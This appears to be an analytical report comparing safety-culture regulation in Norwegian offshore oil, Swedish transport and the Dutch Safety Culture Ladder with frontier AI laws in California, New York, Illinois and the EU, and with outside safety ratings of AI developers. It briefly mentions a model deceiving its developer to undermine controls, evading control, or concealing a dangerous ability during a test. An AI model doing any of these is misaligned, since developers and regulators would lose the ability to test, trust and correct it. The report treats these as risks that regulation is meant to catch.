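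The effect on companies is less clear. Some industry interviewees said they would have run their culture programmes anyway, and that the clause only added weight to discussions that had already begun. One called the regulator very brave and thought the many discussions had been a good process.

*Regulating the Intangible* argues that the vagueness was partly an advantage, because it led confused companies to look for safety where they normally would not. It also points out that other rules are just as vague. Norwegian law requires petroleum activities to be "prudent", and international shipping rules refer to "good seamanship". But the study concedes that the confusion may have diverted attention from design and technical safety.

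The choice of interviewees limits what the study can show. The researchers interviewed officials, who could say whether they now ask better questions, and managers, who could say whether they had useful discussions. They did not interview any frontline workers, who could have said whether lifting operations became safer. They also did not measure accidents or compare Norway with a country that had no such clause. The work of Bye and colleagues comes from the same research project and draws on interviews with six officials, perhaps including some of the same people, so it provides little independent confirmation of what the regulator intended.

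Other researchers were more sceptical. Karlsen and Valen argued in 2011 that the clause was political rhetoric and "window dressing" more than a basis for real regulation. Kringen, who studied the regulator in 2005 and 2006 through documents, interviews and observation, described a strategy that petered out, partly because nobody had made an orderly attempt to work out how the clause related to the existing rules. He warned that a word with so many meanings causes confusion and may distract people from more tangible problems.

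Kringen, like the more favourable researchers, thought that the experiment gave people an opportunity to reflect, and those researchers accept that it also confused people. They disagree about whether the reflection was worth the confusion. The regulator's later choices give the sceptics some support. It went on to promote "barrier management", in which companies check that each safeguard against an accident works and look for conditions that could weaken it, such as a heavy workload. Some officials told Bye and colleagues that companies found this easier to understand because the requirements were concrete. However, all the officials interviewed said that the new approach grew partly out of their experience with the culture clause, so the vague clause may have been a useful step towards it.

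Norway's experience partly fits both sets of predictions. Companies added practices after the law changed, as one would expect if the law lifted them. But many of the new practices were programmes to make individual workers comply, which is close to what one would expect from a trap. Rules that impose a duty about culture on another industry, such as the measure on risk culture in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, may prompt the same response.

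### Sweden and the order of the stages

The Swedish Transport Agency regulates aviation, rail, shipping and road transport, and it made contributing to a high safety culture a key part of its strategy. Since one agency pursued this aim in four sectors, researchers could compare how each sector responded. Companies in aviation, rail and shipping must have a safety management system, but Swedish road transport companies don't have to.

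Nævestad and Phillips (2018), in *The relevance of safety culture as a regulatory concept and management strategy*, found a strong focus on safety culture in aviation and rail, little explicit focus in shipping, and none in road transport. *The limits of soft safety regulation* (2022) cautiously concludes that companies must have a well-functioning management system before they are mature enough to work successfully on culture. In sectors where the law requires such a system, companies worked on matters such as reporting, fair treatment and workers' involvement to keep the system working in practice. Where companies had no system, work on culture seemed to mean only that managers and employees should be committed to safety.

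This supports Hudson's view that companies need the tools of the calculative stage before they can become proactive. Suppose a pilot and a lorry driver who both care about safety each have a near miss. The pilot's airline has a reporting form and an analyst to review the reports. Its culture affects whether the pilot fills in the form honestly and whether the analyst acts on it. The driver's firm has neither, so the driver may tell a colleague, but the firm learns nothing. If this is typical, a law that makes companies set up a safety system gives them tools they can use as their culture improves.

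But the four sectors differ in much more than their management systems. Nævestad and Phillips list eight factors that help explain why the authorities focused on culture to such different degrees. These are the law, the companies' maturity, the regulators' priorities, the regulators' competence and resources, the companies' competence and resources, the structure of the business, the trust between the two sides, and the wish to keep competition fair. A large airline, unlike a haulage firm with three lorries, can employ safety specialists, so it might have both a better system and more interest in culture even if the law required neither. Legislators may also be more willing to require management systems in sectors where companies can already cope with them.

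Four sectors is also a very small sample. If exactly one showed no focus on culture, for reasons unrelated to management systems, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the one without the legal duty.

The study's explanation also partly overlaps with what it tries to explain. If working on culture means improving how people report problems and take part in the management system, a company without such a system can hardly do it. The lack of culture work in road transport may therefore be weak evidence of what drivers and managers there believe.

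The law has required shipping companies to have management systems, but Nævestad and Phillips found little explicit focus on culture in the industry, so a legal duty to have a system does not seem to be enough. Størkersen's doctoral thesis on Norwegian coastal transport suggests one reason. Companies there bought standardised systems that were easy to audit but too complex for their vessels. Inspectors did not check what the systems contained, and they went from inspecting quality to auditing whether a system existed and was in use. Crews who have to follow a manual written by someone else have little reason to treat it as a first step towards a better safety culture.

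Comparing companies within one sector avoids some of these problems. *Safety culture, safety management and risk in road goods transport companies* (Nævestad, Blom and Phillips, 2018) surveyed four groups of Norwegian haulage companies that had gone to different lengths in managing safety. The groups were on different steps of a safety ladder made for goods transport, and those on higher steps had higher safety culture scores. This is better evidence that systems and culture go together, but it does not show which came first. Managers who already cared about safety may have introduced more measures.

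According to Trafikverket, Sweden's transport administration, the Swedish bus industry would like a national requirement for management systems, provided that it did not distort competition. Some foreign operators already compete in Sweden on terms that the industry considers unfair. If Sweden introduced the requirement, researchers could run a stronger test by surveying bus companies before and after, to see whether they went on to work on culture or whether most stopped once they had the systems.

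### A Dutch certificate for culture

In the Netherlands, clients made the ladder a requirement. ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, developed a "safety ladder" with contractors, engineering firms and researchers, and introduced it for some contractors in July 2012. In 2016 it handed the ladder to NEN, the Dutch standards institute, which opened it to all industries and later renamed it the Safety Culture Ladder.

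NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder Manual* (2023) bases the ladder's five steps on the framework of Parker, Lawrie and Hudson, and divides the assessment into 18 characteristics. The steps correspond closely to Hudson's stages, and an NEN brochure calls the culture at step 1 pathological. At step 3, the company has decided which safety rules are important, but compliance is mainly a task for senior managers, and the typical question is "What's in it for me?" At step 4, employees see safety as their own responsibility and ask how they can contribute.

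A company that wants a certificate first assesses itself. Two auditors from a recognised certification body then interview people, visit work sites and score the company against a list of criteria. There are 29 criteria for step 2, another 46 for step 3, 55 for step 4 and 44 for step 5. For many of them, the auditors judge whether the company meets the criterion completely (100 points), largely (80), partly (40) or not at all.

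The criteria cover six aspects of the company, such as leadership, contractors, and incident handling. Under the 2023 manual, a company aiming for step 3 can score up to 7,850 points. It needs 80% of them (6,280) and at least 70% in each aspect. Suppose a contractor gets full marks in every aspect except reporting and learning from incidents, where it gets 990 of 1,650 points (60%). Its total is 7,190 points, or about 92%, but it fails because it missed the 70% minimum in one aspect. The minimum for each aspect avoids part of the problem with averages described earlier.

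NEN also tried not to reward companies for paperwork. At step 3, leadership and involvement account for 31% of the points, and audits and statistics for only 4%. According to the manual, what counts is how and why a company does things, not what it has. *Safety Culture Ladder 2.0* (2023), NEN's revised standard, focuses even more on culture, attitude and behaviour.

Not every company goes through the full procedure, however. Besides the certificate, NEN offers two cheaper kinds of proof:

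- SCL Light: the auditors do 40% of a full audit and issue a statement that indicates a step, up to step 3. The company also draws up a plan for closing the gaps that it has found.
- Approved Self-Assessment: one auditor spends a day checking that the company assessed itself according to the rules. The statement does not mention a step, because the auditor has not judged the culture.

For SCL Light, NEN wants auditors to check that the planned measures are specific, quantifiable and suited to the gaps, but not whether they work. A plan to test every gas alarm by June, with a named person in charge, could pass even if the test consisted of pressing the useless button.

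### From step 2 to step 3

The ladder spread to construction through the Governance Code Veiligheid in de Bouw, a safety code agreed between large clients and contractors. According to the code's guide, *Handreiking Veiligheid in Aanbestedingen* (2026), the parties to the code have required at least step 2 from their partners since January 2022, and at least step 3 since 1 July 2026. Under an earlier edition, *Handreiking Veiligheidsladder* (2020), the kind of proof required depended on the contract's value and how dangerous the work was. Contracts below €100,000 and the smallest firms were exempt. Main contractors had to make sure their subcontractors reached the same step.

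The code is an industry initiative, not a law. Its foreword on Arboportaal (2020), a Dutch website on working conditions, welcomes the initiative and argues that such efforts usually achieve more than rules imposed from above. But public bodies are among the clients, and a contractor that depends on them has about as much choice over whether to follow the code as it would if the code were law.

The first deadline caused a rush for certificates. *Why the Safety Culture Ladder*, a page by the certifier Kiwa, describes "overwhelming" demand and a shortage of capacity at certification bodies. The organisers temporarily relaxed the rules on proof, and a company without the right document could apparently show a signed quotation instead. A signed quotation was evidence that the company intended to buy an assessment, but not evidence about its culture.

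Step 3 is roughly the calculative stage. By requiring it, the clients have in effect answered yes to Andrew Hale's question about whether to be happy if most companies get halfway. Step 3 is a sensible level to require because NEN describes it as the stage where a company asks "What's in it for me?", and a contractor that improves its safety to win contracts is asking the same question.

It is stranger to require step 4, as ProRail (2021) does of the firms that protect people working on the railway. These firms must hold the strictest form of certificate, with a full audit every year. ProRail has reason to be demanding, since a mistake by such a firm could put a track crew in front of a train. But a proactive company is supposed to act out of conviction. A firm that would lose its business without the certificate has good reason to show conviction even if it has none, so the auditors have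 to judge whether the conviction is real.

### Does the Dutch ladder prevent accidents?

De Boer and Van der Beek (2021), in *Ladder tegen het licht*, doubt that auditors can always do so. De Boer teaches safety management, and Van der Beek studies safety culture at the research organisation TNO. They point out that a company may behave differently than usual on the day of the audit. (NEN's manual now includes rules on unannounced visits to work sites, which should help.) They also think it is hard for an auditor to find out how people deal with exceptions to the rules, or to judge something as poorly defined as chronic unease.

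De Boer and Van der Beek worry mainly about the gap between written procedures and actual work. People who write procedures often assume ideal conditions, so workers find their own solutions to what the procedures leave out. For instance, a fitter who lacks the prescribed tool may get the job done with another one. Workers are used to hearing that they must follow the rules, so they become skilled at hiding these solutions, and managers and auditors usually don't see them. De Boer and Van der Beek advise companies to ask workers three questions that don't mention procedures: when a task is difficult, what they do when they are short of time, and whether they have to do anything pointless.

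They also criticise the ladder for placing too many requirements on the behaviour of individual workers and managers, and too few on the company's structure and systems. Norwegian officials made the same complaint about the programmes companies bought from consultants. Norway left culture undefined and the Netherlands divided it into 174 criteria, but much of the effort in both countries went into how individuals behave. This may be because a company can train its workers without changing its deadlines or budget.

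De Boer and Van der Beek think the ladder generally makes companies more aware of safety, especially those near the bottom, though they cite no figures. If they are right, this would fit the prediction that the weakest companies improve most when the law forces them to improve. They knew of no research convincingly showing that companies on higher steps perform better on safety. No such study seems to have appeared since, nor does there seem to be an independent study of how far companies put on a show for the auditor.

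The organisers' early timetable, presented by Van Vulpen, scheduled an evaluation before the move to step 3, which was then due in January 2023. Kiwa's *Implementation dates Safety Culture Ladder* gives January 2024 for the same move, but it took place in July 2026. If anyone carried out the evaluation, its results do not seem to be public. This is a serious omission because the scheme's stated aim, according to Snoeijer and Velsink (2026) in *Veiligheid in Aanbestedingen*, is to prevent unsafe situations and accidents.

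*How can we improve safety culture in transport organizations?* reviews 20 studies of attempts to improve safety culture in road, rail, sea and air transport. Most that measured culture report that it improved, but controlled evaluations are lacking.

Researchers could do a better study using the Dutch deadline of July 2026, by comparing contractors that had to climb from step 2 to step 3 with contractors that had reached step 3 years before. Suppose that serious injuries per 10,000 workers a year fall from 12 to 9 in the first group and from 8 to 7 in the second. The new requirement might then account for about 2 of the first group's drop of 3, since the rate also fell by 1 in the second group. The researchers would have to count injuries that are hard to hide.

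## What do the AI safety laws require, and which stage do those duties resemble?

Norway's regulations and Dutch clients' contracts address safety culture, but the laws on frontier AI deal mostly with things a company can document. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to describe how they manage severe risks, follow that description, and report serious incidents. Only the EU's code of practice addresses culture, in a single measure.

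### Which companies the laws cover

California's *SB 53* (2025) came first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027 and copy most of California's wording. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else.

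All three laws cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (the basic calculations a computer performs). Only "large" developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have to meet the heavier duties, such as writing a safety framework. Smaller developers covered by the laws still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model.

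The EU's threshold is ten times lower. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains that the EU AI Act's safety duties apply to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under EU law but none of the state laws.

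The Act is vague about what these companies have to do, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the detail. Signing it is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and explain how its own methods satisfy it, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and it may get more requests for information. Signatories can show compliance more easily, though following the code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

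### What developers have to write down

The state laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the risks from using its own models internally, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief needs only these to run a copy. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

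The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which the states define narrowly. To meet the definition, a model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helped swindlers cheat two million people out of $1,000 each would probably fall outside the definition, because the $2 billion in damage would be spread over many incidents. The EU code covers similar dangers, adds harmful manipulation, and requires signatories to look for other risks.

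Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

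The code requires more before a release. A signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, but must do so in advance so that they can't relax them as a release date approaches. They could still rewrite the framework, but they would have to record how and why.

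The AI Office sees the whole framework. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. CSET regrets this limited disclosure. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* is more favorable, because several companies had published no framework at all. It also supports the requirement that independent outsiders test the models.

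### Incidents, audits and fines

The main differences between the four regimes are in deadlines, outside checks and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
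| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside checks | The framework must describe the company's use of outside assessors | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Outside evaluators test new models, unless these are similar to or safer than existing ones |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

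For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act provides for the EU fines.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. The states recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require that harm has already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If thieves copy a model's weights but haven't used them yet, a signatory of the EU code has to tell the AI Office within five days. None of the state laws requires an incident report in that case, because nobody has died or been injured.

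This is a serious gap if Reason was right that organisations with good defences have to learn from near misses. The code handles near misses better. A signatory must reassess its framework after a near miss that suggests the risks are unacceptable, and its incident reports must include a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. California's form requires little more than a date and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a small step towards what Reason called a just culture.

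Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

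The auditor, however, verifies compliance rather than safety. If a framework promises one weak test and the company runs it, the auditor can truthfully report compliance, just as an auditor could if technicians pressed the button on the gas sensor every month. But the law also requires the report to include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the company has empowered the senior people responsible for them. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release.

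The fines in the state laws are small. New York's final act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, 90% less than the original version, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million, and the Commission can also demand access to models or order recalls. The Australian company Hopkins described treated dozens of prosecutions as routine, which suggests that the state fines won't worry a large company much. A public lawsuit by a state's attorney general might worry it more, particularly if its customers care about safety.

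### Could Washington override the states?

The state laws may not last in their present form. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that replaced its text (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026, from the law firm Wiley). By then the White House had issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

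Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a June 2026 House draft that would do so for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft seems to have become law by early December 2026.

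The Senate's version would change both who enforces the rules and what they require. Under the state laws, a company has mostly done its duty if it follows its framework, even a poor one. The Senate's version would impose a duty of care, so a court could ask whether the framework was good enough.

The states have prepared for federal rules. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal system instead of the state's. Illinois would let federal rules substitute for its whole act, but only if they include independent audits about as strict as its own.

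### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

One of the EU code's ten safety commitments covers how a company organises its people to manage severe risks. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for these risks among several roles. A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages them. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their own departments create, and another executive, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors them. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the arrangement works. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

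Measure 8.3 then commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture", so that the people in these roles take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. It gives seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework clearly to staff.
2. People can discuss and challenge decisions about severe risks.
3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias.
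4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do it, and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks and has good reason to believe it.

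Measure 8.3 lists seven "examples" joined by "and/or", so a signatory could apparently point to a few of them or to something else entirely. Measure 8.2, by contrast, introduces its list of resources with "including", which the code's glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. Kodama and Chen list several of the seven examples as requirements, which is good advice to a company but stricter than the text. Measure 8.3 still gives a company a better idea of what to do than Norway's clause did.

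Only some of these indicators can be checked without producing a checklist. For example, a company can explain its framework and whistleblower policy in one email a year, which proves only that the email was sent.

Survey results are harder to manipulate, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 people, 40 of whom test models for dangerous abilities. If 10 of the 40 testers and 912 of the other 960 people (95%) feel comfortable raising concerns, the overall result is 92%, even though most of the testers, who are the people most likely to discover a problem, don't feel comfortable raising concerns. The AI Office would need the results for each team, and each team must be large enough for its members to stay anonymous.

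The indicators on challenge, incentives and reports are more promising, because an inspector can follow up particular cases. For each of the last five releases, the inspector could ask who objected, what they objected to, and whether the objection changed the safeguards or the release date. The inspector could also ask whether testers' bonuses depend on releasing a model on time. The code requires signatories to keep records of their key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so the inspector could compare those records with what staff remember.

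Retaliation is the hardest to check. A company with no complaints may treat its critics well, or it may have frightened them into silence. An inspector could look at the later careers of people who raised concerns, but there may be only three or four of them, and people leave AI companies for many reasons.

Even good questions lose their value if inspectors repeat them every year. A company that knows the AI Office will look for objections can make sure the minutes of every release meeting contain one. Those minutes would resemble the daily safety cards on the Deepwater Horizon. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing which cases they review and talking to the people who objected.

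### Sorting the duties by stage

Stages describe companies, not laws. But each legal duty resembles something that companies at a certain stage do of their own accord, according to Hudson's descriptions:

| Duty | Where it applies | Stage it resembles | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and review a framework | All four | Calculative | The company has a documented system for managing its hazards |
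| Publish or submit a report on each new model | All four | Calculative | Staff collect and present data about risk |
| Report incidents by a deadline | All four | Calculative, with a reactive element in the states | Staff record events in a standard form, but most state definitions require harm first |
| Undergo a yearly audit | Illinois | Calculative | An outsider compares practice with documents |
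| Make research and product executives responsible for risk | EU code | Calculative to proactive | Line managers share work that a safety department might otherwise do alone |
| Reassess the framework after near misses | EU code | Proactive | The company acts before anyone gets hurt |
| Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous channel | California, Illinois; the EU code in part | Above pathological, and a condition for proactive | Bad news can travel upwards |
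| Let staff challenge decisions, and act on their reports | EU code, as examples | Proactive | People look for problems, and managers respond |

Most of the duties belong at the calculative stage, and none is generative. A generative duty is hard to imagine, because people in a generative company stay uneasy about safety even after a good year, and a legislature can't mandate that attitude.

Whistleblower protection is hard to assign to a single stage. A ban on retaliation only requires a company to tolerate people who bring bad news, which Westrum considered bureaucratic. But California and Illinois also require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and share the reports and responses with directors every quarter. The monthly update is aimed at the calculative habit of leaving reports unanswered, though a company could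 comply by repeatedly saying that the report is still under review.

The channel need only be open to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Kodama and Chen explain that California law protects all employees who report a violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger that breaks no law is in a weaker position, although everyone at a proactive company is supposed to look for such dangers. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

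### Developers write the rules they must follow

These laws are largely goal-setting. No legislature has listed the tests that a model must pass or the score at which it becomes too dangerous. Developers set both in their own frameworks, and the states can fine them for breaking their own promises.

The comparison with offshore safety law is limited, however, because the state laws don't set a level of safety that models must reach. Most of the laws' requirements are what Hale and colleagues call process rules, such as assessing the risk, reviewing the safeguards and updating the framework. California's legislature says its aim is more transparency, and notes that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. The EU code comes closer to setting a goal, because signatories may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but they define "acceptable" themselves.

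Holding companies to their own promises discourages ambitious promises, as it does with safety cases, and rewards vague wording. If a developer promises to have outside biologists test every major model and then skips that step because it is in a hurry, it has broken its framework and risks a fine. A developer that promised only "appropriate" testing can also skip the outside biologists and argue that its own tests were appropriate.

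Some provisions push companies to do more than mention each subject. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, while California only requires them to describe how they "approach" it. A company that weakens its framework in any of the three states must publish its reasons, which journalists and rivals can then quote. The EU code requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", so a signatory can't fall too far behind the best of its competitors. But none of the state laws requires an official to approve a framework, and a vague one that mentions all ten subjects may well be legal.

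Hudson would appreciate this freedom because a company that finds a better test can adopt it, change its framework and explain why, without waiting for a legislature. The code also recommends wider use of alternative methods if a developer can show that they are at least as safe and more efficient.

### Principles first, rules later?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written before the state laws and the EU code existed, considers how specific such requirements should be. They can range from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as an order to test for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date more easily as circumstances change and can lead to a "box-ticking attitude".

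They recommend starting mostly with principles and making the requirements more specific over time. In the meantime, regulators and third parties should closely watch how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise. Requirements can also differ in how specific they are, so some could be rules from the start.

Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions on which the proposal depends. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators have too little knowledge and visibility but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can cope with uncertainty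 about what the law requires. They concede that firmer rules may be better if these assumptions are wrong.

Two of the assumptions can support firmer rules even if they are true. If developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, they will tend to interpret a vague principle in their own favour. CSET cites assessments from before the code which found that hardly any company had defined how much risk was acceptable, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological terrorism. It adds that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. If regulators have little expertise, they may be unable to tell a good interpretation of a principle from a convenient one. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency. Staff there would find it easier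 to check that a company ran a required test than to judge whether the company chose the right one.

The argument for waiting is strongest for the tests themselves. A protocol that legislators wrote in 2024 would be designed for that year's models, and companies might keep running it after it had stopped detecting anything. The states' definition of a frontier model could become outdated in the same way, because it is based on the computing power used in training, and developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

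Other requirements could already be firm, because the right answer is unlikely to change with the next model. Examples are reporting stolen weights within five days, keeping testers' pay independent of release dates, and giving outside evaluators a minimum amount of time. The EU code recommends at least twenty business days, and little would be lost by making that a rule. Hale and colleagues' argument about emergencies also applies here, since a company that has just discovered a theft should not have to work out whom to call.

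So far the laws follow the first half of the proposal better than the second, because they leave developers a lot of freedom but close oversight mostly hasn't begun. The EU's AI Office was due to receive its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and Illinois's auditors start in 2028. New York can move from principles towards rules most easily. Its new office for frontier AI, funded by developers' fees, may write regulations under the act and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could close the gap on stolen weights without a new law.

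## Where would the ladder place frontier AI developers today?

Most of the duties in the new AI laws resemble the calculative stage of Hudson's ladder, but a company's stage depends on what its people do. To place a frontier AI developer on the ladder, an assessor would first have to check that descriptions drawn from oil companies make sense for AI developers, and would then need evidence of what the developer's people do.

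### What carries over from oil and gas

Much of the ladder also applies to AI developers. At any company that does dangerous work, it makes sense to ask whether people hide bad news, whether managers follow up on reports and who may stop a job. The answers are harder to interpret at an AI developer, though.

An oil company can count injuries per million hours worked, but AI developers have no comparable figure because their accidents are few and recent and nobody has agreed what to count. Injury rates are a poor guide to disasters, so this matters less than it seems. Developers can also record what their models do, so a near miss may leave a trace even if no employee reports it. But a doubling of alerts in a month could mean either that the models became more dangerous or that the company ran twice as many of them.

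The hazards are also less well understood. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that older industries learned about safety gradually, from accidents. They doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some possible harms are irreversible or global and models' abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably. A model might also conceal a dangerous ability during a test, which a physical hazard such as methane cannot do. For a model more capable than any before it, many of the worst accidents would fall in the column of Shell's risk matrix for events nobody has heard of. Calculative methods therefore cover less of the danger at an AI developer than at a refinery.

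Another difference is who gets hurt. A welder who ignores a gas alarm may die in the fire, which gives welders a personal reason to complain about bad alarms. Most of the people an AI model might harm work outside the company that develops it. Chemical plants can harm outsiders too, as the cloud at Seveso did, but in AI this is the normal case. Hudson's account of how organisations climb the ladder relies on people feeling a personal need to change. AI researchers may well fear a catastrophe that would include them, but that is a more abstract reason to question a test procedure than a welder has to question a gas alarm.

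Developers are also growing fast, and Hudson thought that large organisations become bureaucratic unless they resist it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding about six years ago, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Suppose a developer grows from 1,000 to 2,000 employees in a year, while 100 of the original 1,000 leave. Only 900 of the 2,000, or 45%, were there a year earlier, so a culture survey from that time would not cover most of the current staff. Newcomers who can't pick up habits from experienced colleagues need written procedures, which pulls a company towards the calculative stage.

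Finally, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, do a lot of the work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on one mathematical problem. A Japanese news site's detailed account of the document adds that training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026)). A technician on an oil platform may hear a leak, but at an AI developer an automated monitor usually has to detect the problem first. An assessor should therefore ask how people respond to the monitor's alerts as well as how they respond to each other.

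### What the outside ratings measure

The broadest outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents, research papers, test results and a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains, which contain 37 indicators in total. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

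| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
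| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for preventing the most extreme harms, along with how it monitors and controls its own models. No company got more than a D+ for it. Anthropic got a D+ here but a B+ for sharing information, a gap that its overall grade doesn't show. Averaged scores from Hearts and Minds workshops have the same problem.

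None of the domains measures safety culture itself, and some indicators have little to do with it. One is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is better evidence of its leaders' opinions than of how its staff handle danger. The governance domain comes closest. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and one of those covers the company's reporting culture and its record with whistleblowers. However, the companies themselves answered the questionnaire's 16 questions about whistleblowing, and their answers may be more favorable than their employees' would be.

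The index rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but finds that Meta undermined the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways. An assessor who read only the policy might have placed Meta at the calculative stage or above on this point, while one who looked at how Meta enforced the agreement might have called it pathological.

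Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked only at documents, scoring the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Risk culture is one of the governance topics. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

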